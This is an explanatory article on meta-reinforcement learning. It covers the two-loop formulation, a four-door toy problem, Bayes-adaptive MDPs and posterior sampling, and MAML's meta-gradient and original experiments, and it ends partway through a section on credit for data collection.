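# Meta-Reinforcement Learning: How Agents Learn to Adapt Quickly to New Tasks

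## Learning to learn across a distribution of tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a system trains on many related tasks and learns a procedure for learning new ones quickly, often within a few attempts. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot cook in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, so the robot trains in many of them until it can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar one. The researchers acknowledge that this is an aspiration. Experiments have mostly used simpler problems, such as simulated robots that must work out how fast they are supposed to run.

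Meta-RL is motivated by the large amount of data that ordinary RL needs. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) points out that the best Atari-playing agents of the day needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one game, while the human player they were compared with had practised for 2 hours. The paper attributes the gap mostly to the lack of a good prior, because the agent, unlike the person, has to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch. Meta-RL tries to give the agent that prior through training.

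### Acting and learning in a single task

Researchers usually model an RL environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution P₀ over initial states, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps before the run ends. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

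A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from an initial state to the horizon, and a trajectory τ is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The return G(τ) is the sum of the trajectory's rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. The goal of ordinary RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return over an episode.

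Many RL methods search for that policy by following a policy gradient. Let φ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent would like to know how the expected return J(φ) changes as φ changes, but it does not know the environment's dynamics and cannot differentiate through them. A small piece of algebra gets round this. The probability of a whole episode is a product:

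P(τ) = P₀(s₀) · Π_t π_φ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and φ appears only in the terms that come from the policy. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the expected return comes out as

∇J(φ) = E[ G(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_φ(a_t | s_t) ]

and the unknown dynamics have dropped out. The agent runs a batch of episodes, averages the quantity in the brackets and moves φ a small step in that direction, which makes the actions from high-return episodes more probable. The average is over episodes that the current policy generates, so every further step needs fresh episodes, as Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) note in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Data collection of this kind is called on-policy, and it is a large part of why RL is slow.

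### Tasks, trials and two loops

In meta-RL, each task is an MDP drawn from a task distribution, p(M). Training only requires the ability to sample tasks from p(M), not an explicit formula for it. The agent spends H episodes in each sampled task. This series of episodes is called a trial, and when it ends, the agent faces a new task. The terms vary between papers, which causes confusion. Beck and colleagues also call a trial a "lifetime", while Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, call it an "episode" and use "trial" for a single choice within it.

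Meta-reinforcement learning uses two loops that learn at different speeds. Within a trial, the inner loop turns the agent's experience in the current task into a policy for that task. Across trials, the outer loop slowly improves the inner loop. The inner loop is a function f_θ that maps the data D gathered so far in the trial to the task parameters φ = f_θ(D), which change to suit each task. Only the outer loop trains the meta-parameters θ.

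This is deliberately abstract because it has to cover very different designs. In one, θ is a network's starting weights and φ is the weights after one or two policy-gradient steps on the new task. In another, θ is all the weights of a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, and φ is the state of that memory. The weights stay frozen during the trial, and everything the agent learns about the task is stored in the memory.

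Any RL algorithm, including those written by hand, is a function from data to a policy. Meta-RL learns this function, f_θ, from a set of training tasks. Beck and colleagues say this still takes human effort, which shifts from designing the algorithm to designing the training tasks and the form that f_θ may take.

The outer loop needs a score to improve, and the usual one is

J(θ) = E_{M ∼ p(M)} E_D [ G(τ_K) + G(τ_{K+1}) + … + G(τ_{H−1}) ]

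with the episodes of a trial numbered from zero. Draw a task, let the inner loop run for H episodes in it, add up the returns from episode K onwards, and average over tasks and over the luck of each trial. The number K, the "shots", is how many episodes at the start of the trial do not count. During them the agent may try anything. With K = 0 there is no such grace period: the agent's first clumsy attempts count as much as its last polished ones, and exploration has to pay for itself.

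### Four doors

A toy problem illustrates the objective. One of four doors hides a reward of 1. The rewarded door is equally likely to be any of the four and stays the same for a whole trial, which has four episodes. In each episode, the agent opens one door. Each task is an MDP with one state, four actions and a horizon of one step, and the four tasks in the distribution differ only in their reward function.

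Suppose first that the reward from every episode counts. A policy that never adapts has a 1/4 chance of reward in each episode, whether it always opens the same door or picks one at random, so its total reward averages 4 × 1/4 = 1.

A policy can instead try a new door in each episode until it finds the rewarded one, then keep opening that door. It finds the rewarded door in the first, second, third or fourth episode with probability 1/4 each, for a total reward of 4, 3, 2 or 1. The average is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.5, the highest any policy can achieve without outside information. A policy that reaches this maximum is called Bayes-optimal. An agent that knows the right door from the start gets 4. Learning within the trial therefore raises the average from 1 to 2.5, and the remaining gap between 2.5 and 4 comes from not knowing the task at the start.

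The choice of K affects how exploration is scored. An agent might open a different door in each of the first three episodes, regardless of what it finds, and then open the door with the reward in the fourth. It can always do this because by then it has either found the reward or ruled out the other three doors. With K = 3, only the last episode counts, so this agent scores a perfect 1, the same as an agent that stops searching once it finds the reward. With K = 0, the first agent earns an average of 3/4 over the first three episodes combined and 1 in the last, for a total of 1.75.

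| Policy | All four episodes count (K = 0) | Only the last counts (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 1 | 0.25 |
| Opens three different doors, then the paying one | 1.75 | 1 |
| Searches until it succeeds, then repeats | 2.5 | 1 |
| Knows the answer | 4 | 1 |

Training with K = 3 therefore doesn't favour an agent that searches more efficiently. If the agent is then deployed where every episode counts, it may continue to search inefficiently. An unscored exploration period suits a robot that can practise in an empty warehouse before its shift much better than it suits a medical device.

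### What may differ between tasks

In the doors example, only the rewards vary. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game in which some tracks are more slippery than others, so the dynamics vary but the rewards do not. The usual formulation lets rewards, dynamics and initial states differ between tasks but keeps the state and action spaces the same. Finn and colleagues wrote in 2017 that any aspect of the MDP may change, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe the shared spaces as a practical assumption, not a theoretical requirement. Nearly all work makes this assumption because it lets one network with fixed inputs and outputs handle every task.

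Test tasks are normally new samples from p(M), the same distribution the training tasks came from. Researchers sometimes deliberately test on out-of-distribution tasks, which p(M) is very unlikely to produce or cannot produce, and these are much harder.

The length of the trial varies too. Beck and colleagues call a problem few-shot when the agent has a handful of episodes and many-shot when it has hundreds or more. Most meta-RL research is few-shot with many tasks, like the doors example. Many-shot research aims at general-purpose learning algorithms, and some of it uses a single long task, with meta-learning running alongside ordinary training. They know of no research on few-shot learning with a single task, where the trial would end before the agent had learned anything about how to learn.

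### Three neighbouring problems

Multi-task RL also trains one agent on a distribution of MDPs, but the agent's input identifies the current MDP. In the doors example, the input would include the number of the door with the reward, and the agent would earn 4. Multi-task RL is generally the easier problem because the agent doesn't have to find out which task it faces. Finn and colleagues use an agent with this information in their experiments as an upper bound on what adaptation could achieve. But if the task description is only a label, it gives no information about tasks outside the training set. An agent that has learned to drive on tracks 1 to 16 gets no help from the label "track 17", while one that has learned to judge grip from its first few skids may still adapt.

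Pretraining followed by fine-tuning trains one policy for the best average return across all the tasks, then continues training it on the new task. Unlike meta-RL, the pretraining doesn't reward a policy for being a good starting point. The doors are an extreme example. Within a single episode, every policy has a 1/4 chance of reward, so pretraining scores a policy that picks at random the same as one that always opens door 1. But if the reward is behind door 3, an agent certain to open door 1 will never receive it, so policy-gradient training will never change the policy. Meta-training scores the meta-parameters by the returns after adaptation, so it gives the two policies different scores. Finn and colleagues describe their method as training a model "to be easy to fine-tune", and on some of their simulated running tasks, conventional pretraining did worse than starting from random weights.

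Supervised meta-learning uses the same two loops, and several algorithms serve both fields, but its tasks are fixed datasets. In one experiment by Finn and colleagues, each task is to fit a sine wave with an unknown amplitude between 0.1 and 5.0 and an unknown phase, and training supplies ten points from the curve for each adaptation, whatever the learner does. In meta-RL, the policy being adapted also collects the data for its own adaptation, so a bad early policy yields bad data. An agent that only opens door 1, for example, can never gather evidence that door 3 gives a reward. This is why Duan and colleagues stress that their agent has to learn to explore, which has no real counterpart in supervised meta-learning, as well as to exploit what it already knows.

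### What the training costs

Meta-RL requires extensive training up front so that an agent can later learn new tasks quickly. In one of the field's simplest experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 problems, each consisting of 100 choices between two options whose odds of reward were unknown. Training therefore took two million choices. They then froze the weights, and the network learned each new 100-choice problem using only its memory.

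Whether meta-training is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will need to adapt and how much harm its mistakes do in each phase. If meta-training takes C environment steps and saves c steps on every new task compared with learning from scratch, it breaks even after C/c tasks. A robot built for one kitchen would not face that many tasks, but robots sold to a hundred thousand households may face far more. Steps in the two phases are often not equivalent, because meta-training can run in simulation or in a supervised laboratory, while adaptation happens in a real kitchen, where mistakes can break things.

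Another drawback, less visible than computing time, is that an inner loop fitted to one family of tasks may be worse at others. The agent searching the doors has learned that the prize stays put. In a game where the prize never appears behind the same door twice, returning to that door would earn nothing after the first success, and a slower, more general learner would eventually overtake the agent. According to Beck and colleagues, meta-learning improves sample efficiency at test time but reduces it in training, and also sacrifices some generality at test time.

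### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded in this thesis that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were far too weak. In the early 1990s he proposed neural networks that modify their own weights. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, call this perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but say its generality makes the learning rules very hard to train. The term "meta-RL" seems to go back to a 1996 paper by Schmidhuber and others that used no neural network. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias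 with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, had an agent keep the changes to its own policy that made it gain reward faster. Thrun and Pratt (1998) gave a definition that is still useful in the opening chapter of *Learning to Learn*, a book that collected such work. By their definition, an agent learns to learn if it improves faster on each new task, on average, than it did on past ones.

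In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell took the step that mattered most for later work, in supervised learning. They trained a recurrent network on a series of related functions and, at each step, gave it the correct answer from the previous step. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained network could then learn a new function with its weights fixed, using only the changing activity of its memory. In 2016, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI independently applied this approach to RL, replacing the correct answer with the agent's last action and the resulting reward. Finn and colleagues introduced a method in 2017 that keeps ordinary gradient steps as the inner loop and learns only the initial weights. Most of the meta-RL literature dates from after 2016, and much of it builds on one of these two designs.

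## The best possible behaviour when the task is unknown

With four doors, the best policy is clearly to try new doors until one gives a reward, then stay with it. Most task distributions are too complicated for the best policy to be this obvious. Decision theory defines it for any task distribution by making the agent's uncertainty about the task part of the state. In small cases, the same method can also compute the policy.

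### A trial as one long episode with a hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment's state changes as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Beck and colleagues describe a meta-RL trial as a POMDP whose hidden state at step t is the pair (M, s_t), where M is the identity of the task and s_t is the ordinary state within it. The whole trial is a single episode of the POMDP. When an episode of the task ends, the POMDP continues with M unchanged and moves the agent to a fresh initial state.

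At each step the agent observes o_t = (s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}), which consists of the current state, its last action and the reward that followed. POMDPs outside meta-RL usually leave the reward out of the observation, but here the agent needs it because the reward function is part of what it doesn't know. In the doors problem the state never changes, so an agent that saw only the state would learn nothing. Seeing only the reward wouldn't help either, since an empty door rules something out only if the agent knows which door it opened. The agent also needs to know its last action when the dynamics are unknown, since a long skid is much stronger evidence of ice after a light touch on the brake than after an emergency stop.

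An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In a POMDP, the agent generally needs its whole history of observations, or a summary that keeps everything relevant to future decisions, called a sufficient statistic. For meta-RL, the belief is known from theory to be such a statistic.

### The belief and how it changes

The belief b(M) is the probability that the current task is M, given everything the agent has seen in the trial. Before the first step it equals the task distribution p(M). Suppose the agent then takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

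b′(M) = b(M) · P_M(s′, r | s, a) / Σ_{M′} b(M′) · P_{M′}(s′, r | s, a)

Tasks that made the outcome likely gain probability and the others lose it. The denominator keeps the total at 1. With four doors, the belief starts at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). If door 1 is found empty, the belief becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Evidence is usually less clear-cut. Bordais and Raskin, in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, use a deck with two copies of one card and a single copy of another, where the player must work out which card is the double. If the player starts out 3/4 sure that it is card 2, drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. Drawing card 1 therefore leaves the player less certain than before. A single observation can increase uncertainty (measured as entropy) in this way, but on average uncertainty never rises, because the hidden task stays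 fixed.

The agent's policy doesn't appear in the update. The agent chooses its actions from its history, without access to M, so the probability of each choice is the same under every task and cancels out. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) derives this formally. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the same point in causal terms. An agent has to treat its own past actions as interventions and only their results as evidence, so having opened door 2 is no reason to think that door 2 pays.

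### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest transition, so the pair (s, b) has the Markov property that s alone lacked. This turns the POMDP back into an MDP, whose states are these pairs. Researchers call the pairs hyperstates and the construction a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its rewards and transitions are averages under the belief:

R⁺(s, b, a) = Σ_M b(M) · R_M(s, a)

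P⁺(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σ_M b(M) · P_M(s′, r | s, a)

As in any MDP, one can find the optimal policy by working backwards from the end. Let V_n(s, b) be the highest expected total reward with n steps left, and V_0 = 0. Then, leaving out discounting,

V_n(s, b) = max_a [ R⁺(s, b, a) + Σ_{s′, r} P⁺(s′, r | s, b, a) · V_{n−1}(s′, b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after seeing s′ and r. The policy that picks the maximising action everywhere is the Bayes-optimal policy.

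In *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis on computing such policies, Duff (2002) called the search for one "a sort of meta-problem" and defined optimality relative to the distribution of environments the agent is likely to meet. Meta-RL researchers now state their goal in a very similar way. Beck and colleagues note that the Bayes-adaptive objective exactly matches the meta-RL objective when K, the number of initial episodes whose rewards are not counted, is zero. For larger K, the two match if the rewards of the first K episodes are set to zero.

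The equation has no separate term for exploration. An action's value is its immediate expected reward plus the value of the hyperstate it leads to, and a more precise belief raises the value of that hyperstate only if it leads to better decisions later. The agent therefore explores, in the words of *VariBAD* (2019), "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon". A robot cook would gain nothing from studying the pictures on the kitchen wall, however uncertain it was about them. In the racing game of Hoppmann and Scholz, the Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times to test the grip, which loses time in the first episode but saves more in later ones.

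### A sign beside the doors

In a variant of the four-door task, the agent can also read a sign that gives the number of the rewarded door. Reading it takes one episode and gives no reward. An agent that reads the sign first and then opens that door earns 0 in the first episode and 1 in each of the others.

| Episodes in the trial | Try doors until one pays | Read the sign first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
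| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The sign is worth reading only if the agent has at least two episodes. With a single episode, the information comes too late to use, so the agent should open a door.

The backward calculation also shows what to do in the middle of a trial. Let m be the number of doors that could still hold the reward and n the number of episodes left. Opening one of those doors succeeds with probability 1/m, and the agent then collects 1 in all n episodes. Otherwise it has m − 1 doors and n − 1 episodes left. Reading the sign is worth n − 1. So

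V(m, n) = max[ n/m + (1 − 1/m) · V(m − 1, n − 1), n − 1 ]

With one door and one episode left, the value is 1. With two of each, opening a door is worth 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1.5 and reading the sign is worth 1, so the agent should open a door. With three of each, both options are worth 2. With four of each, opening a door is worth 1 + 3/4 · 2 = 2.5 and reading the sign is worth 3, so the agent should read the sign. The right amount of exploration depends on the agent's belief and the time left, so a fixed rule such as "always gather information first" gets some of these cases wrong.

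The best behaviour also depends on the task distribution. Suppose the reward is behind door 1 with probability p and the other three doors share the rest equally. Over four episodes, opening door 1 first earns an average reward of 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, which is more than the 3 earned by reading the sign if p exceeds 1/2. "Bayes-optimal" means optimal for a particular distribution, so an agent trained with p = 0.9 would skip the sign even if all the doors were now equally likely.

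### Why exact computation fails

The door problem is easy because m and n describe every situation that can arise. In most problems, different histories lead to different beliefs, and the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as Duff's thesis describes. A small example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has 4^d hyperstates at depth d, which is about a million after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. With continuous states or many unknown parameters, there may be no usable formula even for updating the belief.

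Planning can be hard even when there are only a few possible tasks. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied how to protect a threatened Australian bird, the Gouldian finch, when four experts disagree about how the population will respond to four possible measures. Each expert's opinion is one candidate MDP, and the manager must act while finding out which is right. They proved that finite-horizon problems of this type are PSPACE-complete, as hard as finite-horizon POMDPs in general. No fast algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. With two population states and the four experts' models, a standard exact method took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead. Planning can be much faster when the method uses the problem's structure. On another version, with 81 population states and two models, planning four steps ahead took 704 seconds with the standard method and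 0.59 seconds with one that took advantage of only the model being hidden.

Bordais and Raskin find another advantage of a fixed hidden task. For certain goals defined over an endless run, many questions about general POMDPs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in all cases. But when the only thing hidden from the agent is which of finitely many environments it is in, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of success to any precision, though the algorithm may need an enormous amount of memory.

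Bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, are an important exception. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, point out that optimal strategies for them can be computed with relatively little effort by giving each option a score called a Gittins index. For larger MDPs, one approach is to simulate many possible futures from the current hyperstate. The search method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) saves computation by not updating the belief inside each simulation, and its choices converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations goes to infinity. It still needs an explicit prior over tasks and a good deal of computation while the agent is acting.

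### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling takes much less computation because the agent keeps a belief over tasks but doesn't plan for how that belief will change. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one task at random from its belief and follows the optimal policy for that task until the episode ends. Then it updates the belief and draws again. The idea dates from 1933 and is also known as Thompson sampling, especially for bandits. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, credit Strens with introducing it to RL. An agent could redraw at every step, but Ortega and colleagues warn that its behaviour may then become unstable as it keeps switching between plans.

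Posterior sampling explores because an uncertain agent draws different tasks in different episodes. As the belief narrows, the draws become more alike and the agent explores less. Osband and colleagues proved that its expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the task from the start, grows no faster than τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. Here τ is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the true task and the sampled task have the same probability distribution. So the agent's regret equals, on average, the gap between what its policy would earn in the sampled task and what it earns in the real one, and that gap shrinks as the agent gathers data.

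Yet posterior sampling never reads the sign. An agent that knew which door hid the reward would simply open it, so reading the sign is not optimal in any of the four tasks. Whichever task the agent samples from its belief, it therefore opens a door. It chooses at random among the doors still possible and earns an average of 2.5 over four episodes, 0.5 less than the optimum. With a hundred doors, it would waste 49.5 episodes on average, whereas reading the sign takes one. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) contains a very similar example, in which one action yields a small reward that reveals the best action. Thompson sampling never takes that action, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of options.

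This doesn't contradict the regret bound, which concerns the long run. Half a point hardly matters over a thousand episodes with four doors, but it is a sixth of the achievable reward over four episodes, and few-shot meta-RL trials are about that short. Osband and colleagues state that their method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

Committing to one guess for a whole episode can also make exploration inefficient. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that has to find the stove somewhere along a curved counter. The robot's best strategy is to follow the counter until it reaches the stove. With posterior sampling, the robot instead picks one possible spot per episode, walks to it, and, if the stove isn't there, tries another in the next episode.

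Posterior sampling can also explore too much. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that it may do badly when time is short and a good option is already available. Suppose that in the last episode an agent believes a reward of 1 is behind door 1 with probability 0.6 and behind door 2 with probability 0.4. Opening door 1 gives an average reward of 0.6. Posterior sampling opens door 2 in 40% of cases, which lowers the average to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the agent has no later episode in which to use what it learns.

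The 2014 paper's remedy is to choose the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about the best action. With four doors, reading the sign has an expected regret of 1 and yields 2 bits, a ratio of 0.5, while trying a door has an expected regret of 0.75 and yields about 0.81 bits, a ratio of 0.69. The rule therefore picks the sign, but it would do so even in a one-episode trial because it ignores how much time is left. The rule is intended for long horizons, where this matters little.

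### Learning what is too hard to compute

Meta-RL replaces the calculation with training on sampled tasks, so it does not need the explicit prior and updating procedure that classical Bayesian methods require. An optimal policy can depend on either the full history or the belief, which allows two broad designs. In the first, a network with memory learns a general function from history to action. In the second, the designer trains part of the system to produce an explicit belief and trains a policy to act on it. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sorts existing methods this way, with RL² in the first group and variBAD in the second.

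Ortega and colleagues explain why the first design can work even though Bayes' rule isn't built into it, starting with prediction. Suppose we draw a coin with an unknown bias, uniform between 0 and 1, toss it ten times, and train a recurrent network to predict each toss from the earlier ones, then repeat this with many coins. The network is never given the bias. But of all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, about 3/5 continue with heads, and 3/5 is exactly the Bayesian prediction after those tosses. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, and predicting the true fraction minimises it. The network thus learns the results of Bayesian updating by fitting a curve to samples. Ortega and colleagues call this amortisation, meaning that the demanding computation for inference is done in advance, during training,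 and the trained network only has to run.

The argument also implies that the network's memory must hold the counts of heads and tails in some form, because the correct prediction after n tosses is (heads + 1)/(n + 2). The memory can ignore the order of the tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation. The states formed a lattice very similar to the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

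When the agent acts as well as predicts, the result depends on the training objective. One of their recipes trains the agent to imitate experts who know the task. The agent can't tell which expert to copy, so it learns to choose each action with the probability that an expert would take it, which amounts to Thompson sampling. In the doors example, the experts never read the sign, so the trained agent won't either. Their other recipe trains the agent on its own total reward over the trial. The optimum is then the Bayes-optimal policy, which does read the sign. They consider this far more challenging than imitation, since the optimal policy isn't known in advance.

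The behaviour described so far is the best solution to the training problem, and Ortega and colleagues admit that it is "a very strong assumption" that training finds it. The network needs enough memory, and its behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalises. In the worst case, when every history calls for a different response, the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial, much like the number of hyperstates. But in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) report that trained agents closely matched Bayes-optimal ones in simple prediction and bandit problems.

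With an explicit belief, the designer can train on predicting the task, or its rewards and transitions, as well as on the return. A policy that receives the whole belief, including its uncertainty, can in principle learn to read the sign. If the policy receives only a single task drawn from the belief, it is doing posterior sampling, and more training won't teach it to read the sign. PEARL works this way, and *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) lists it among the methods that miss the optimal policy even with unlimited meta-training.

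## Learning a starting point for gradient steps: MAML

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues published in 2017, learns within a trial using an existing mechanism, the policy-gradient step, whereas a network that reads the whole history and a policy that acts on an explicit belief both need a new one. MAML's outer loop trains only the weights from which that step starts. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any network that gradient descent can train.

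### One round of training

Each round begins with a batch of tasks from p(M). In each task, the agent runs N episodes with the initial weights θ, estimates the policy gradient from them and takes one step of size α:

φ = θ + α ∇J_M(θ)

Here J_M is the expected return in task M, and φ is the weights adapted to that task. The agent then runs a second batch of episodes with φ, since policy gradients need fresh data after every step. The returns in the second batch show how well the adaptation worked, and the outer loop moves θ a small step in the direction that would have increased those returns.

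```
start with random weights θ
repeat:
    draw a batch of tasks from p(M)
    for each task M in the batch:
        D    = N episodes in M with policy π_θ
        φ_M  = θ + α · (policy gradient at θ, estimated from D)
        D'_M = new episodes in M with policy π_φ_M
    θ = θ + β · sum over M of the gradient, with respect to θ,
                of the return of π_φ_M, estimated from D'_M
```

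On a new task, the trained agent runs only the lines that collect D and compute φ, which it can repeat for any number of steps. The score does not include the returns of the first batch, so N corresponds to K, the number of free episodes in a trial.

### A gradient through a gradient

The last line of the algorithm needs the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of J_M(φ) with respect to θ. Moving one initial weight θ_j has two effects on the adapted weights. It shifts the starting point, and it also changes the step, because the gradient at the new starting point is different:

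∂φ_i/∂θ_j = (1 if i = j, otherwise 0) + α · ∂²J_M(θ)/∂θ_i∂θ_j

By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is therefore

∇_θ J_M(φ) = (I + α ∇²J_M(θ)) · ∇J_M(φ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²J_M(θ) is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The factor on the right is an ordinary policy gradient for the adapted policy, and the bracket converts it into a direction for the initial weights. With several inner steps, the formula has one such bracket for each step.

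A network with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries. MAML doesn't have to store them, because it uses only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which standard deep learning software can compute with an extra backward pass.

### MAML behind four doors

The four-door problem is small enough to work through by hand. Let the weights be four numbers called logits, z₁ to z₄, one per door. The agent opens door i with probability p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₄)), so equal logits give each door a probability of 1/4.

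Suppose the reward is behind door 1, so the expected return is p₁. Its derivative is p₁(1 − p₁) = 3/16 with respect to door 1's logit, z₁, and −p₁p_j = −1/16 with respect to each of the other logits. A gradient step of size 8 raises z₁ by 1.5 and lowers the others by 0.5. z₁ is now 2 higher than the others, and the probability of opening door 1 rises from 0.25 to e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71.

Every initial policy earns 0.25 on average before adapting, but their average earnings differ widely after one step. In this table, the remaining probability is divided equally among the other three doors.

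| Initial chance of opening door 1 | Average reward before the step | Average reward after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 97% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The meta-gradient thus pushes the initial policy towards the uniform one. An agent that almost always opens door 1 hardly responds to a reward behind another door, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is close to zero.

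These figures use the exact gradient, which an agent could compute only if it already knew the task. A real agent estimates the gradient from episodes, each weighted by its return. Opening an empty door gives a return of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it, whereas a Bayesian learner would rule that door out. With a single episode, the agent finds the reward a quarter of the time and becomes almost certain to open the right door next time. Otherwise, its policy doesn't change. On average, its chance of opening the right door next time is 0.44. Averaging the gradient estimate over 20 episodes, with the same step size, raises that chance to 0.69.

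The agent can recover some of the lost information by using a baseline, an estimate of the expected return that it subtracts from the actual return before computing the gradient. With a baseline of 1/4, an empty door counts as −1/4, and a step of size 8 cuts the chance of opening it again to 0.04. The average return after one episode rises from 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is the most any learner could achieve after opening one door.

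Collecting episodes in batches also makes exploration less efficient. A searching agent can always identify the right door after three episodes. MAML collects all three episodes with the same initial policy, which may open the same door twice, so it finds the reward with probability 37/64. Without a baseline, and with a step so large that one success makes the policy always choose that door, MAML opens the right door with probability 0.68 after the update, compared with 1 for the searching agent.

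### The original experiments

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated movement tasks. In the simplest, a point had to reach a goal somewhere in a unit square. It observed only its own position, and its reward at each step was the negative squared distance to the goal. The other tasks used two robots, a flat "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Each robot had to run at an unknown target speed in one set of tasks, and either forwards or backwards in another.

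The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The inner step used the plain policy gradient with a baseline, and the outer loop used trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Finn and colleagues trained MAML with one inner step of size 0.1 and, at test time, halved the step size for any further steps. They compared MAML with pretraining on all the tasks, with random initial weights, and with an oracle that received the goal as an input.

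Networks starting from MAML's weights adapted much faster than those starting from pretrained or random weights. They also kept improving over further steps, even though training had rewarded only performance after the first step. The paper's appendix gives average returns for two of the problems. It also includes a variant in which the inner loop changes only a context vector, a few extra numbers that the network receives as input.

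| Problem and method | Before adapting | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, MAML | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Point, context vector only | −42.42 | −13.90 | −5.17 | −3.18 |
| Half-cheetah direction, MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
| Half-cheetah direction, context vector only | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

A single gradient step uses more data than the phrase "one step" suggests. Each step on the half-cheetah used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 4,000 interactions, and the ant needed twice as many to learn its direction. Training used far more data. Each round on the running problems covered 40 tasks, and training lasted up to 500 rounds. If the second batch in each task was as large as the first, that comes to up to 160 million interactions.

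The half-cheetah result is also less impressive than the jump from −51 to 293 suggests. The direction problem has only two tasks, forwards and backwards, and the agent had practised both, so the result shows that one gradient step can switch a policy between two behaviours it was trained for. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) call half-cheetah a weak benchmark and advise researchers to "stop using" it. They say a linear policy can solve it and an agent can learn it from random weights in a few gradient steps.

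### Credit for collecting useful data

The formula for the meta-gradient assumed an exact inner step. When the agent estimates the step from a batch D, the initial weights affect both how φ is computed from D and which episodes D contains. A good initial policy should therefore collect data that helps the update distinguish between tasks. An estimator that ignores the effect of the initial weights on D gives the policy no credit for collecting such data.

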